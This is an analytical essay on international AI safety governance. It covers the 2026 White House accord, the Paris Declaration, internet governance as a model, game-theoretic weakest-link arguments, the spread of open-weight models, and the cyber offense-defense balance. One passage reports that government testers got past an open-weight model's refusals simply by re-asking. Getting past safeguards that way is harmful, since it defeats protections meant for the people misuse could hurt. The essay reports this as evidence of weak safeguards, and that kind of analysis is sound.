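On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and for unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
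3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He suggested that about ten people would watch over it.

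The outside auditor and the board committee improve on the 2023 commitments, which included no way to monitor compliance. But each company picks its own auditor, and Görgen points out that no public authority receives the reports. The White House also announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company might face a consumer protection suit for lying to customers about its compliance, but it would probably face no penalty for quietly doing a poor job.

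Orchestration means supporting a third party that can put pressure on AI companies, for example by paying evaluators or by buying AI only from developers that have passed an independent audit. The accord is not really orchestration, because the government enlisted the companies whose conduct it wanted to change. The signatories disagree about what should come next. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

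### The Paris Declaration

A broader group signed the declaration of 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories, who include the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

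The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share information about serious incidents. Developers commit to being able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which goes further than rules that apply only to products on sale. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

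Other passages are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that allows little evaluation now can keep doing so. They only acknowledge the risk that safeguards will be removed from open-weight models and the importance of addressing it.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach |
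|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The company, through its safety framework and its agreement with the evaluator | METR at Anthropic; METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | The evaluator can publish its findings, subject to redaction; the company decides what to change |
| White House accord | The president and six companies | An internal team, an auditor whom the company chooses, and a committee of its board | No stated penalty |
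| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies; national authorities set or recognize the detailed standards | National authorities and independent evaluators | No penalty in the declaration; national law may supply one |

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Paris text lacks enforcement power. It also notes that the text sets no shared limits on risk. Without such limits, two companies could find the same dangerous capability in their models, one could release its model while the other withheld it, and both could say they had kept their word.

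President Macron, who hosted the meeting, defends the result by pointing out that the participants agreed to evaluate the most advanced models independently and publicly, share warnings of serious incidents, and make developers take responsibility. His government and its partners also expect to build on the text. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

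This is a reasonable defense of signing the declaration, but it doesn't answer the criticism of its contents. Developers promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize, so the nine governments could strengthen the declaration by writing strict standards into their own laws. If they leave it to the companies to tighten the standards, they may wait a long time. The American chemical industry took more than fifteen years to require members of Responsible Care to get outside certification.

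## Is internet governance a usable precedent for AI?

Like the Paris Declaration, the internet's technical standards have no penalties of their own, yet nearly every network follows the main ones. Tens of thousands of separately owned networks exchange traffic without a world agency to supervise them. This example appeals to people who want decentralized AI governance because it is global and has lasted for decades.

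### Who does what

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. Five regional registries assign numerical addresses to networks in their parts of the world. ICANN coordinates names, so that a name such as example.org has only one holder, and it gives the registries large blocks of numerical addresses to assign.

The IETF has no members and takes no votes. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how its working groups decide by "rough consensus". The chair asks for objections to a design instead of counting its supporters. The group has to answer every technical objection, though it need not accommodate them all. If a hundred people support a design and five have found a flaw that nobody has dealt with, there may be no consensus. At meetings the chair sometimes asks each side to hum, to gauge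 opinion without a count. Participants also want to see "running code", or working software. Resnick complained that some groups had begun treating the hum as a vote.

Use of the resulting standard is voluntary. The standard describes how to do something for people who want to do it, and the IETF does not try to "mandate its use" or police it, according to *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004).

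A current proposal called ASPA shows how a standard develops. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and they accept many of these announcements without checking them. If a small network wrongly announces a good route to a bank, some of the bank's traffic may go to that network. Under ASPA, each network publishes a signed list of the providers that connect it to the rest of the internet, so other networks can reject announcements that arrive by an implausible path.

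Engineers drafted ASPA, and an IETF working group has been revising it. The group now publishes a standard only when several implementations work together. In February 2026 the draft was close to the group's last call for objections, and publication late in the year looked possible, according to *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) by APNIC, the registry for Asia and the Pacific. Networks can ignore ASPA indefinitely, but some had already begun to adopt it. Open-source projects had released working versions, and the European registry had let its members publish their lists. During 2025 the number of networks publishing lists rose from 87 to 556, which was about 0.5% of all networks. By the middle of 2026 the share was about 2.5%, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026).

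### The end of American oversight

Looking up any name on the internet depends on the root zone, a single file that records where to find each top-level domain, such as .com or .fr. Until 2016, ICANN processed changes to this file under a contract with the US Commerce Department. The contract also covered allocating address blocks and maintaining the lists of numbers that protocols use.

Lawrence Strickling ran the agency that supervised the contract. In *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling on Protecting Internet Freedom* (2016), he called the agency's role in root zone changes "largely clerical" because it only confirmed that ICANN had followed the agreed procedures. The contract gave the agency no power over ICANN's budget or board. Some governments still cited the American role as a reason to hand the work to the United Nations.

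In March 2014 the United States announced that it would give up this role but would not hand it to another government or an intergovernmental body. Companies, engineers, civil-society groups and governments then held more than 600 meetings and calls to work out a replacement. Four American states sued to stop the handover. A federal court in Texas refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

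ICANN's main customers, such as the registries and the IETF, now set the terms of its technical work in direct agreements. ICANN's board also answers to an "Empowered Community" of five groups, which represent the address registries, the operators of country domains, people concerned with generic domains such as .com, governments, and ordinary users. Together they can reject a budget or dismiss the whole board. They must also approve changes to ICANN's fundamental bylaws, which requires three groups in support and no more than one objecting (ICANN, 2026). ICANN remains a California corporation, and the groups can enforce these powers under California law. The arrangement therefore still relies on American courts, even though it was meant to operate without American supervision.

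In the Internet Governance Project's *ICANN's Accountability and Transparency* (2022), several people who had worked on the handover judged that the reforms appeared to be working as intended. Routine oversight does seem to work. The community has twice reviewed how ICANN handles the root zone and related naming work, and in July 2026 the Empowered Community approved minor changes to the review schedule.

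Its record in disputes is more limited. Its powers were first invoked against ICANN in 2025, when the users' committee tried to force ICANN to begin an overdue review of its own accountability. *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* (Murphy, 2025) reports that no other group supported the petition. The country-domain group objected that the constant reviews had become a vicious cycle and needed rethinking. In May 2026 the board approved a bylaw that allowed further delay. The committee petitioned again, warning in its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (ALAC, 2026) that the next accountability review might not report until September 2029, nine years after the last one. That petition also lapsed without support.

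The other groups may have thought the committee was wrong. But the Empowered Community has not yet overruled ICANN's board, and the board was able to postpone reviews that the bylaws required.

### The argument for the precedent

Kerry and colleagues cite ICANN as evidence that self-organized governance by stakeholders can last internationally. (Kerry worked on the handover, first in government and later as a lawyer.) They also caution that AI raises a much broader set of policy questions than moving data between networks, and that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet afterward. The point about security and privacy matters most for catastrophic risk, where there is little room to add protections later.

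A more recent version of the argument responds to a call led by Finland and Norway in September 2026. More than 30 countries asked for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, and proposed exploring a new international institution that could set standards and help verify compliance. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing but doubts that the institution is the right answer. He argues that the internet's organizations are effective partly because each has a narrow job within a wider system, and that they developed as problems appeared, as did the computer emergency response teams that deal with attacks. For AI, he wants countries to build up their own evaluation institutes and connect them, so that a test in London is comparable with one in Nairobi and news of a vulnerability crosses borders.

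Komaitis concedes that AI has a "far more concentrated architecture" than the internet. He thinks this strengthens the case for spreading expertise, since governments otherwise depend on a few companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. He is right about the dependence, but concentration also makes the internet's methods harder to copy. Any engineer can read an IETF standard and try it out, whereas an outside institute can test an unreleased model only with the developer's permission. Komaitis lists controlled access to models among his network's needs, but the institutes would get it only if the developer agreed or a government required it.

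Networks also need one another. A network that rejected the common protocol would cut itself off from the people its customers want to reach, but a frontier developer can sell its model even if its rivals use different safety tests or none.

### Two games

Game theory makes this difference clearer. Suppose two parties must each decide whether to follow a common rule. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the first party's payoff, then the second's. Higher is better, and the numbers are only illustrative.

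| First party | Second party | Two networks choosing a protocol | Two developers deciding whether to finish safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | Follows | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Follows | Breaks | 0, 1 | 0, 4 |
| Breaks | Follows | 1, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Breaks | Breaks | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The networks have a coordination problem, and the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ only in the payoff for breaking a rule that the other party follows. That payoff is 1 for a network, because it cannot exchange traffic properly, and 4 for a developer, because it reaches the market while its rival is still testing.

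Let *p* be the chance that the other party follows the rule. Then the average payoffs are:

network: 3*p* for following, 1 for breaking

developer: 3*p* for following, 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1 for breaking

A network should follow the rule if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do so. Reassurance is therefore enough to get both to follow it, and once they do, neither wants to stop. But a developer always gains 1 by breaking the rule, however much it trusts its rival. If both developers break it, each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both followed it.

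Restraint in AI development is not always a prisoner's dilemma. If a developer thinks that a rushed release could ruin it, its payoff for breaking the rule alone may fall from 4 to below the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, and the game becomes one of coordination. People who disagree about how dangerous a model is may therefore disagree about which game its developers are playing. Developers who expect to deal with each other for years may also cooperate, as players often did in Ostrom's experiments once they could talk. A fine of 2 for breaking the rule would make following it the better choice whatever a developer's rival did, but somebody would have to detect the breach and collect the fine.

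Several AI tasks resemble the choice of a protocol:

- Test formats: if evaluators report results in the same way, each can use the others' work.
- Incident classes: if a hospital in Brazil and a regulator in South Korea sort AI accidents into the same categories, both can spot a pattern sooner.
- Content provenance: a record of where an image came from is much more useful if every company's software can read it.

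Decentralized bodies already do much of this work. Kerry and colleagues found that a British database listed about 254 AI standards, adopted or in development, and that the main international committee had members from 59 countries. The OECD is developing ways to report incidents.

However, each of these tasks is close to another in which people gain by defecting. A developer loses little by adopting a common test format, but could lose a great deal by delaying a model that did badly on the test. A category for near misses does not give companies a reason to report them. People who spread fake images will remove the record of where the images came from.

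### IPv6 and secure routing

Even coordination can take decades. The internet's older addressing system, IPv4, has room for only a few billion devices. Engineers designed its replacement, IPv6, in 1998. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users who reached it over IPv6 first passed 50% on 28 March 2026. The average across several sources was 43%. France had reached 73%, but Spain was at 10% and Egypt at 4%.

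IPv4 and IPv6 devices cannot communicate directly, so a network that switched early had to pay for the change and still keep IPv4 running to reach everybody else. Much of the benefit also depended on other networks switching. This is close to the table's payoff of 0 for following a rule alone. Many operators kept their IPv4 equipment and had customers share addresses. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) argues that the slow pace was not a failure, because established companies reasonably wanted a return on their earlier spending, while newer ones, such as India's Reliance Jio, had good reason to start with IPv6. That is a fair defense of IPv6, since people could keep using the internet in the meantime, but it would not justify taking 28 years to get a protection against catastrophe to half of the world's developers.

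Secure routing is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. In the main protection, which is older than ASPA, the holder of some addresses signs a record of which network may announce them, and other networks filter out announcements that contradict the record. Signing protects the signer's own addresses. A network that filters also protects other people's addresses, but it risks dropping legitimate traffic and annoying its customers. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that operators worldwide tend to sign first and put off filtering for reasons like these.

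The adoption figures fit this explanation. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reports that signed records covered a majority of IPv4 routes for the first time in May 2024. By 29 June 2026, they covered 67% of all routes. Filtering is much patchier. Ipregistry cites an older measurement in which only 12.3% of networks had full protection and 36.2% did no filtering.

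Partial filtering still does a lot of good. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that routes contradicting the signed records rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because many of the largest networks reject them. It also reports that China's share of signed routes rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, after its national registry began publishing records for the main internet providers. Signing is easier than filtering, but one central registry made more progress in under four months than China's networks had made in years of voluntary adoption.

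### The single root

The internet has no central governing body, as Kerry and colleagues say, but its decentralized parts need central records to work properly. Its many networks share one root zone for domain names. If two organizations published rival versions of it, the same name could take one person to her bank and another to a stranger's website. Similarly, a single body hands out blocks of addresses so that two registries do not assign the same ones.

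The organization that keeps this record needs very little power. ICANN applies policies that its customers have written, and it cannot order a network to adopt IPv6 or filter bad routes. Networks use the common root because they would be worse off using a different one. A worldwide register of AI incidents, with a single number for each event and a common set of categories, could work in much the same way. A global core that could make a developer delay a dangerous model would need authority that ICANN has never had.

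## Does the least careful actor set the level of risk?

Many people who want a world body with the power to delay a dangerous model argue that caution elsewhere is worth little if one developer can ignore it. They see AI as a weakest-link problem, a situation in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. The argument has four premises:

1. Some harms from AI would cross every border.
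2. One actor could cause them alone.
3. Sooner or later, some actor with that ability will be careless.
4. Decentralized governance cannot compel that actor to take more care.

If all four premises are true, decentralized governance cannot protect people from those harms, however well it works in most places. The first is hard to dispute for an engineered pathogen, though most everyday harms from AI stay close to where they start. The other three are less certain.

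### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Economists traditionally assumed that a shared benefit depends on the total of everyone's efforts. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. If *xᵢ* is each participant's effort and *X* is the protection that everybody gets, the three rules are:

sum: *X* = *x₁* + *x₂* + … + *xₙ*

weakest link: *X* = the smallest *xᵢ*

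best shot: *X* = the largest *xᵢ*

In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to international problems. Cutting greenhouse gases follows the sum rule. Discovering a vaccine is a best-shot problem, as with the polio vaccines, which American researchers developed and the whole world could use. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because a single country where it survives can reinfect the others.

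Barrett also counted defense against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem. He expected countries to spend too little on preventing an attack, because each gets only a fraction of the benefit and cannot rely on the others to do their part. They would put more into limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

Hirshleifer's conclusion was more hopeful. He found that people's efforts fall short of the ideal by less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and by more under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can leave the work to others, because anyone's shortfall lowers the protection for all. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the predicted pattern.

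This is only partly reassuring about AI. A player in such a game loses money when the group's protection is poor, whereas a developer may think the danger is exaggerated or expect other people to suffer most of the harm. Nobody knows how much testing makes a frontier model safe, and this kind of uncertainty makes things worse. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports an experiment in which players did not know how much effort would be enough. The uncertainty was especially damaging under the weakest-link rule, because the others could not make up for one person's low contribution.

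The three test cases do not all follow the same rule. Misuse is closest to a weakest link, because attackers can choose their tool. If five models could help someone design a pathogen and one has poor safeguards, attackers will use that one, and the safeguards on the other four will not stop them. Loss of control is closer to a sum, since each developer adds its own chance of an accident. A race makes the least careful developer matter more, because its rivals cut their own testing to keep up. Some safety research is a best shot. If one developer found a reliable way to keep models under control and published it, every other developer could use it, though some might not.

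### Twenty actors or three

Suppose that 20 actors each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that their accidents are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁰ ≈ 18%

| Actors | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 3 at 1% | 3% |
| 2 at 1%, one at 10% | 12% |
| 20 at 1% | 18% |
| 19 at 1%, one at 10% | 26% |
| 19 at 0.5%, one at 10% | 18% |

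The careless actor causes most of the risk in the group of three, but not in the group of 20, where the 19 careful actors alone would produce a 17% chance of an accident. In that larger group, halving the careful actors' risk does as much good as making the careless actor behave like the rest. So for accidents, the careful majority's precautions matter a lot, and the number of actors matters more than the conduct of the worst one.

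### When well-meaning actors disagree

A large group can do something dangerous even if all its members have good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine people who all want what is best for the world, any of whom can take some step alone. Each estimates whether the step would do more good than harm. If it would in fact be harmful, and each person has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one of *N* people takes the step is

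1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

In one example, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to act. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 50% with four people and would be about 97% with 20. This is called the unilateralist's curse. It arises because the most optimistic person decides for everybody, and the most optimistic estimate in a large group is usually too high.

One of their historical cases is the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and all four kept the secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, believed that nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Releasing a model's weights is a similar decision, because one company can publish a capability even if nine others judge it too dangerous to release.

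People who know about the curse can allow for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that even in a group of four, each person should be far more cautious than someone deciding alone. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that the curse doesn't affect every kind of decision-maker. The post is right, and developers have good reason to ask why their rivals are holding back. But knowing about the curse won't restrain a company that mainly wants to be first.

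### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom takes the weakest-link argument further. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The secret would have leaked, and at least a few people would have used it to destroy cities.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

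- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

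Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true. He thinks general protection against inventions like the easy bomb would take real-time surveillance of everybody, so even if the hypothesis is true, a world agency that inspected a few AI developers would not be enough. He also describes narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. National governments could require this, but a country that refused would again leave the others exposed.

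In a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that people who look for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance should also look for unfamiliar drawbacks. This is a serious objection to universal surveillance, because a government that could watch everyone would be very hard to remove if it turned out badly. It has less force against monitoring DNA suppliers.

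### How many actors are there?

The second premise depends on how many actors could cause a catastrophe. Few actors can build a frontier model. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023 and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

The group within a year of the frontier is larger, with at least ten companies, all in the United States or China. Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 include at least eight companies with models as capable as o3, one of the best a year earlier. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. Other measurements from 2026 add DeepSeek and Amazon.

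The chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips that developers use, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Staying at the frontier is also getting more expensive. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

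Catching up to a capability takes much less computing than reaching it first. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 6.6 × 10²⁵ computing operations. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Its training took about one-eleventh as much computing, only 6% of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A law with a fixed threshold could therefore cover the first company to reach a dangerous capability and miss the ones that follow.

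Once somebody publishes the weights, others don't have to train anything. Most recent estimates put the best open-weight models between three and eight months behind the best closed ones:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, or six on a stricter test. It thinks these figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies do not always release their best closed models.
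- CAISI, the American government's center for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

In hacking, leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute. In October, Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months.

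The models are also cheap to use. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $12.50 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5, but would have paid $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card have matched frontier models within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

None of this proves that an existing open-weight model could cause a catastrophe. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and it warns against extending its results to other capabilities, which would include biology. But if a frontier model becomes able to cause a catastrophe, about ten companies could probably match it within a year. If any of them published their model's weights, far too many people to count would be able to misuse it.

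### Carelessness and compulsion

The third premise is easy to believe about ten competing companies, and some evidence already supports it. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

The fourth premise is partly wrong. Decentralized governance includes national governments, and each of the ten companies has one that could order it to withhold a model. So far neither the American nor the Chinese government has made much use of this power over open-weight models. Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly did not cover open ones as of August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught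 the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Decentralized governance lacks a way to compel either government.

Barrett argues that an agreement between two countries is the easiest kind to enforce. If each cuts its pollution only as long as the other does, a country that cheats loses the benefit of the other's cuts. The threat to stop is believable because neither would want to keep cutting alone. In a larger agreement, the other members often prefer to continue without the cheater, just as countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol without the United States. The United States and China could make a similar two-country bargain about the most dangerous models without creating a world agency, if each could detect the other's cheating.

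### Help, pressure and holdouts

Some weak links are weak because they are poor, and others can help them. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) shows mathematically that making it easier for even one participant to contribute benefits everyone. Smallpox is the best example. According to figures that Barrett cites, about $98 million in international aid helped to eradicate a disease that had been costing the world $1.35 billion a year. The effort still nearly failed, and its success may have depended on a break in Sudan's civil war. Rich countries and large developers could similarly pay for security and testing at smaller AI companies. But the countries that received smallpox aid wanted to get rid of the disease, whereas free testing would do little to change a company that skips tests to save time.

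Powerful states can also apply pressure. The Montreal Protocol combined payments to developing countries with restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. Chips offer similar leverage over AI, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced ones to China since 2022, although it has changed the terms several times. These restrictions make it harder to train the next frontier model, but they have little effect on people running models they have already downloaded. They also give no one leverage over the United States. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found that tying trade to the supply of a global public good produces at best a coordination game, in which each country still has to expect the others to cooperate.

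Even if nobody can prevent a careless release, defenders may be able to limit the damage. AISI treats the lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones as time for people with the closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The least careful actor still sets the level of risk for any harm that defenders cannot contain.

Supporters of decentralization point out that treaties have holdouts too. There is no world government to force states to join, and Barrett warns that a treaty may be the wrong tool for a weakest-link problem because success requires every state to take part. The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one state can block an agreement. If 20 states must all ratify a good treaty, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will reject it.

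This reply weakens the case for a world body but does not show that the world would be safe without one. The Montreal Protocol started with holdouts, and its payments and trade restrictions eventually helped bring in every country. An AI treaty could try the same approach with states that want chips.

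## If powerful AI spreads, can defense keep up with attack?

Treaties and trade restrictions are meant to keep dangerous models away from careless actors. Another strategy is to assume that the models will spread anyway and to strengthen society's defenses against the harm they could do. If this worked, it would solve much of the weakest-link problem.

### Spreading AI and building protection

The best-known proposal for helping defense keep up is d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, introduced it in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and developed it in *d/acc* (2025). He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they endanger, and to prefer those that do not give more power to a central authority. He thinks the two aims support each other because small communities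 can look after themselves when defense is easy, but when attack is easy, somebody may offer to protect everyone else and then never give up power.

He illustrates the idea with a new virus in 2042. A software update lets people's pocket air testers recognize it, and filters already remove much of it from indoor air. Any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if infected. This partial cooperation is enough to end the outbreak within two months because the defenses that need no decisions from anyone already greatly reduce the spread.

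Two related ideas are less tied to decentralization. Nick Bostrom's "differential technological development" means delaying dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones. Buterin is skeptical of delaying technologies because whoever cheats gets ahead, although he grants that nuclear non-proliferation has succeeded so far. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that a capability gets cheaper after its discovery, so controls on developers mostly delay its spread. They say society should use the delay to make harmful uses harder, limit the damage they do and prepare to recover from them.

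### Who would pay for it

Some of the defenses already exist, and they have very different owners and paymasters.

| Defense | Who runs it | Who pays | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot fail in certain ways | Software makers and universities | Research agencies and buyers with critical systems | The software's users |
| Rapid patching | Software makers write the fix and each owner installs it | Both, although volunteers maintain a lot of open-source code | The owner, and anyone its machines could infect |
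| Air filtration | Building owners | Owners and tenants | People in the building |
| Pathogen monitoring, for example of wastewater | Public health agencies and laboratories | Mostly taxpayers | Everyone, including people abroad |
| DNA-synthesis screening, which checks orders for dangerous sequences and suspicious customers | Companies that make DNA to order | Those companies and their customers | Strangers everywhere |

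Filtering indoor air is the closest parallel here to insulating a house in Ostrom's argument about climate. It reduces colds and smoke in an office even if no pandemic comes, so the owner has a reason to act alone. Screening orders, by contrast, adds cost and delay for a DNA company and brings it almost no benefit. Members of an industry consortium have screened voluntarily since 2009, but a buyer refused by one company can look for another that doesn't screen. Screening therefore needs a law, preferably the same one in many countries.

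Investors will fund some defenses. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours promoted a program for founders of defensive start-ups alongside its interview with Buterin. But start-ups need customers, and it isn't obvious who would buy protection that mostly benefits other people. A strategy that relies on defensive technology still needs public money for monitoring and screening.

### What happens when both sides get stronger

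The strategy of spreading powerful AI widely depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to cause harm compared with preventing it at a given level of technology and spending. Wide access makes people safer if each improvement in AI helps defenders more than attackers, but it makes things worse if attackers benefit more, even when most users mean well.

People use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists among them the temptation to attack, the amount of damage and the difficulty of an operation, and concludes that asking which side is ahead is less useful than asking how to help defense. That is sensible advice for a security agency, but a company deciding whether to publish a model needs to know which side the release will help.

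Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe gave the most useful account of how the balance changes, in a 2019 paper that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarizes. They found that when both sides invest little, further investment tends to favor the attacker, but when both invest a lot, it tends to favor the defender. A simple model shows why this could happen with software. Suppose a program has *n* flaws, and each side independently has a chance *f* of finding any one of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed:

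chance of a way in = 1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *f*))ⁿ

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance of a way in, with ten flaws |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better AI could make software much less safe before making it safer, because the danger is greatest when attackers and defenders are both moderately good at finding flaws. If both search badly, the attacker usually finds nothing, and if both search almost perfectly, the defender has already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds.

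The good outcome at the end depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find. If they find 99% of the flaws but repair only 90% of those, the chance that attackers can get in rises from 9% to 68%. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly says that finding flaws can leave an organization worse off if it has no process for dealing with them, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* warns that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is little comfort to companies that do not invest in defense at all.

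Some technologies may never come to favor the defender. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's results varied widely, and that missiles probably favor the attacker. It suggests that some uses of AI in biology may too, because even an excellent protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxin developed with a weaker one.

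### The patching race

Even if a fix exists, it takes time to reach everyone. Suppose the owners of vulnerable machines fix half of the remaining ones every 30 days. After *t* days,

share still exposed = 0.5^(*t*/30)

An attack on day 5 finds 89% of the machines exposed. If defenders had a 30-day head start, the same attack would come on their day 35 and find 45% exposed. The benefit is much larger if people also patch faster:

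| Time to fix half of the remaining machines | Exposed on day 5, no head start | Exposed with a 30-day head start |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 89% | 45% |
| 7 days | 61% | 3% |

Letting defenders use a powerful model before everyone else could help them keep up with attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could look for flaws in their own software. A developer that publishes a model's weights on the day it finishes training gives defenders no such head start, unless they already have access to a comparable closed model.

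The calculation overstates defenders' advantage in two ways. First, their head start ends when attackers learn of the flaw, and publishing a patch can reveal it. Second, halving the number of exposed machines does not halve the danger to an organization whose machines are all on one network, because an intruder may need only one. If the organization has 1,000 machines, about 450 are still vulnerable on day 35. At the slower rate, getting down to one vulnerable machine would take 300 days.

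### Cyberattacks in 2026

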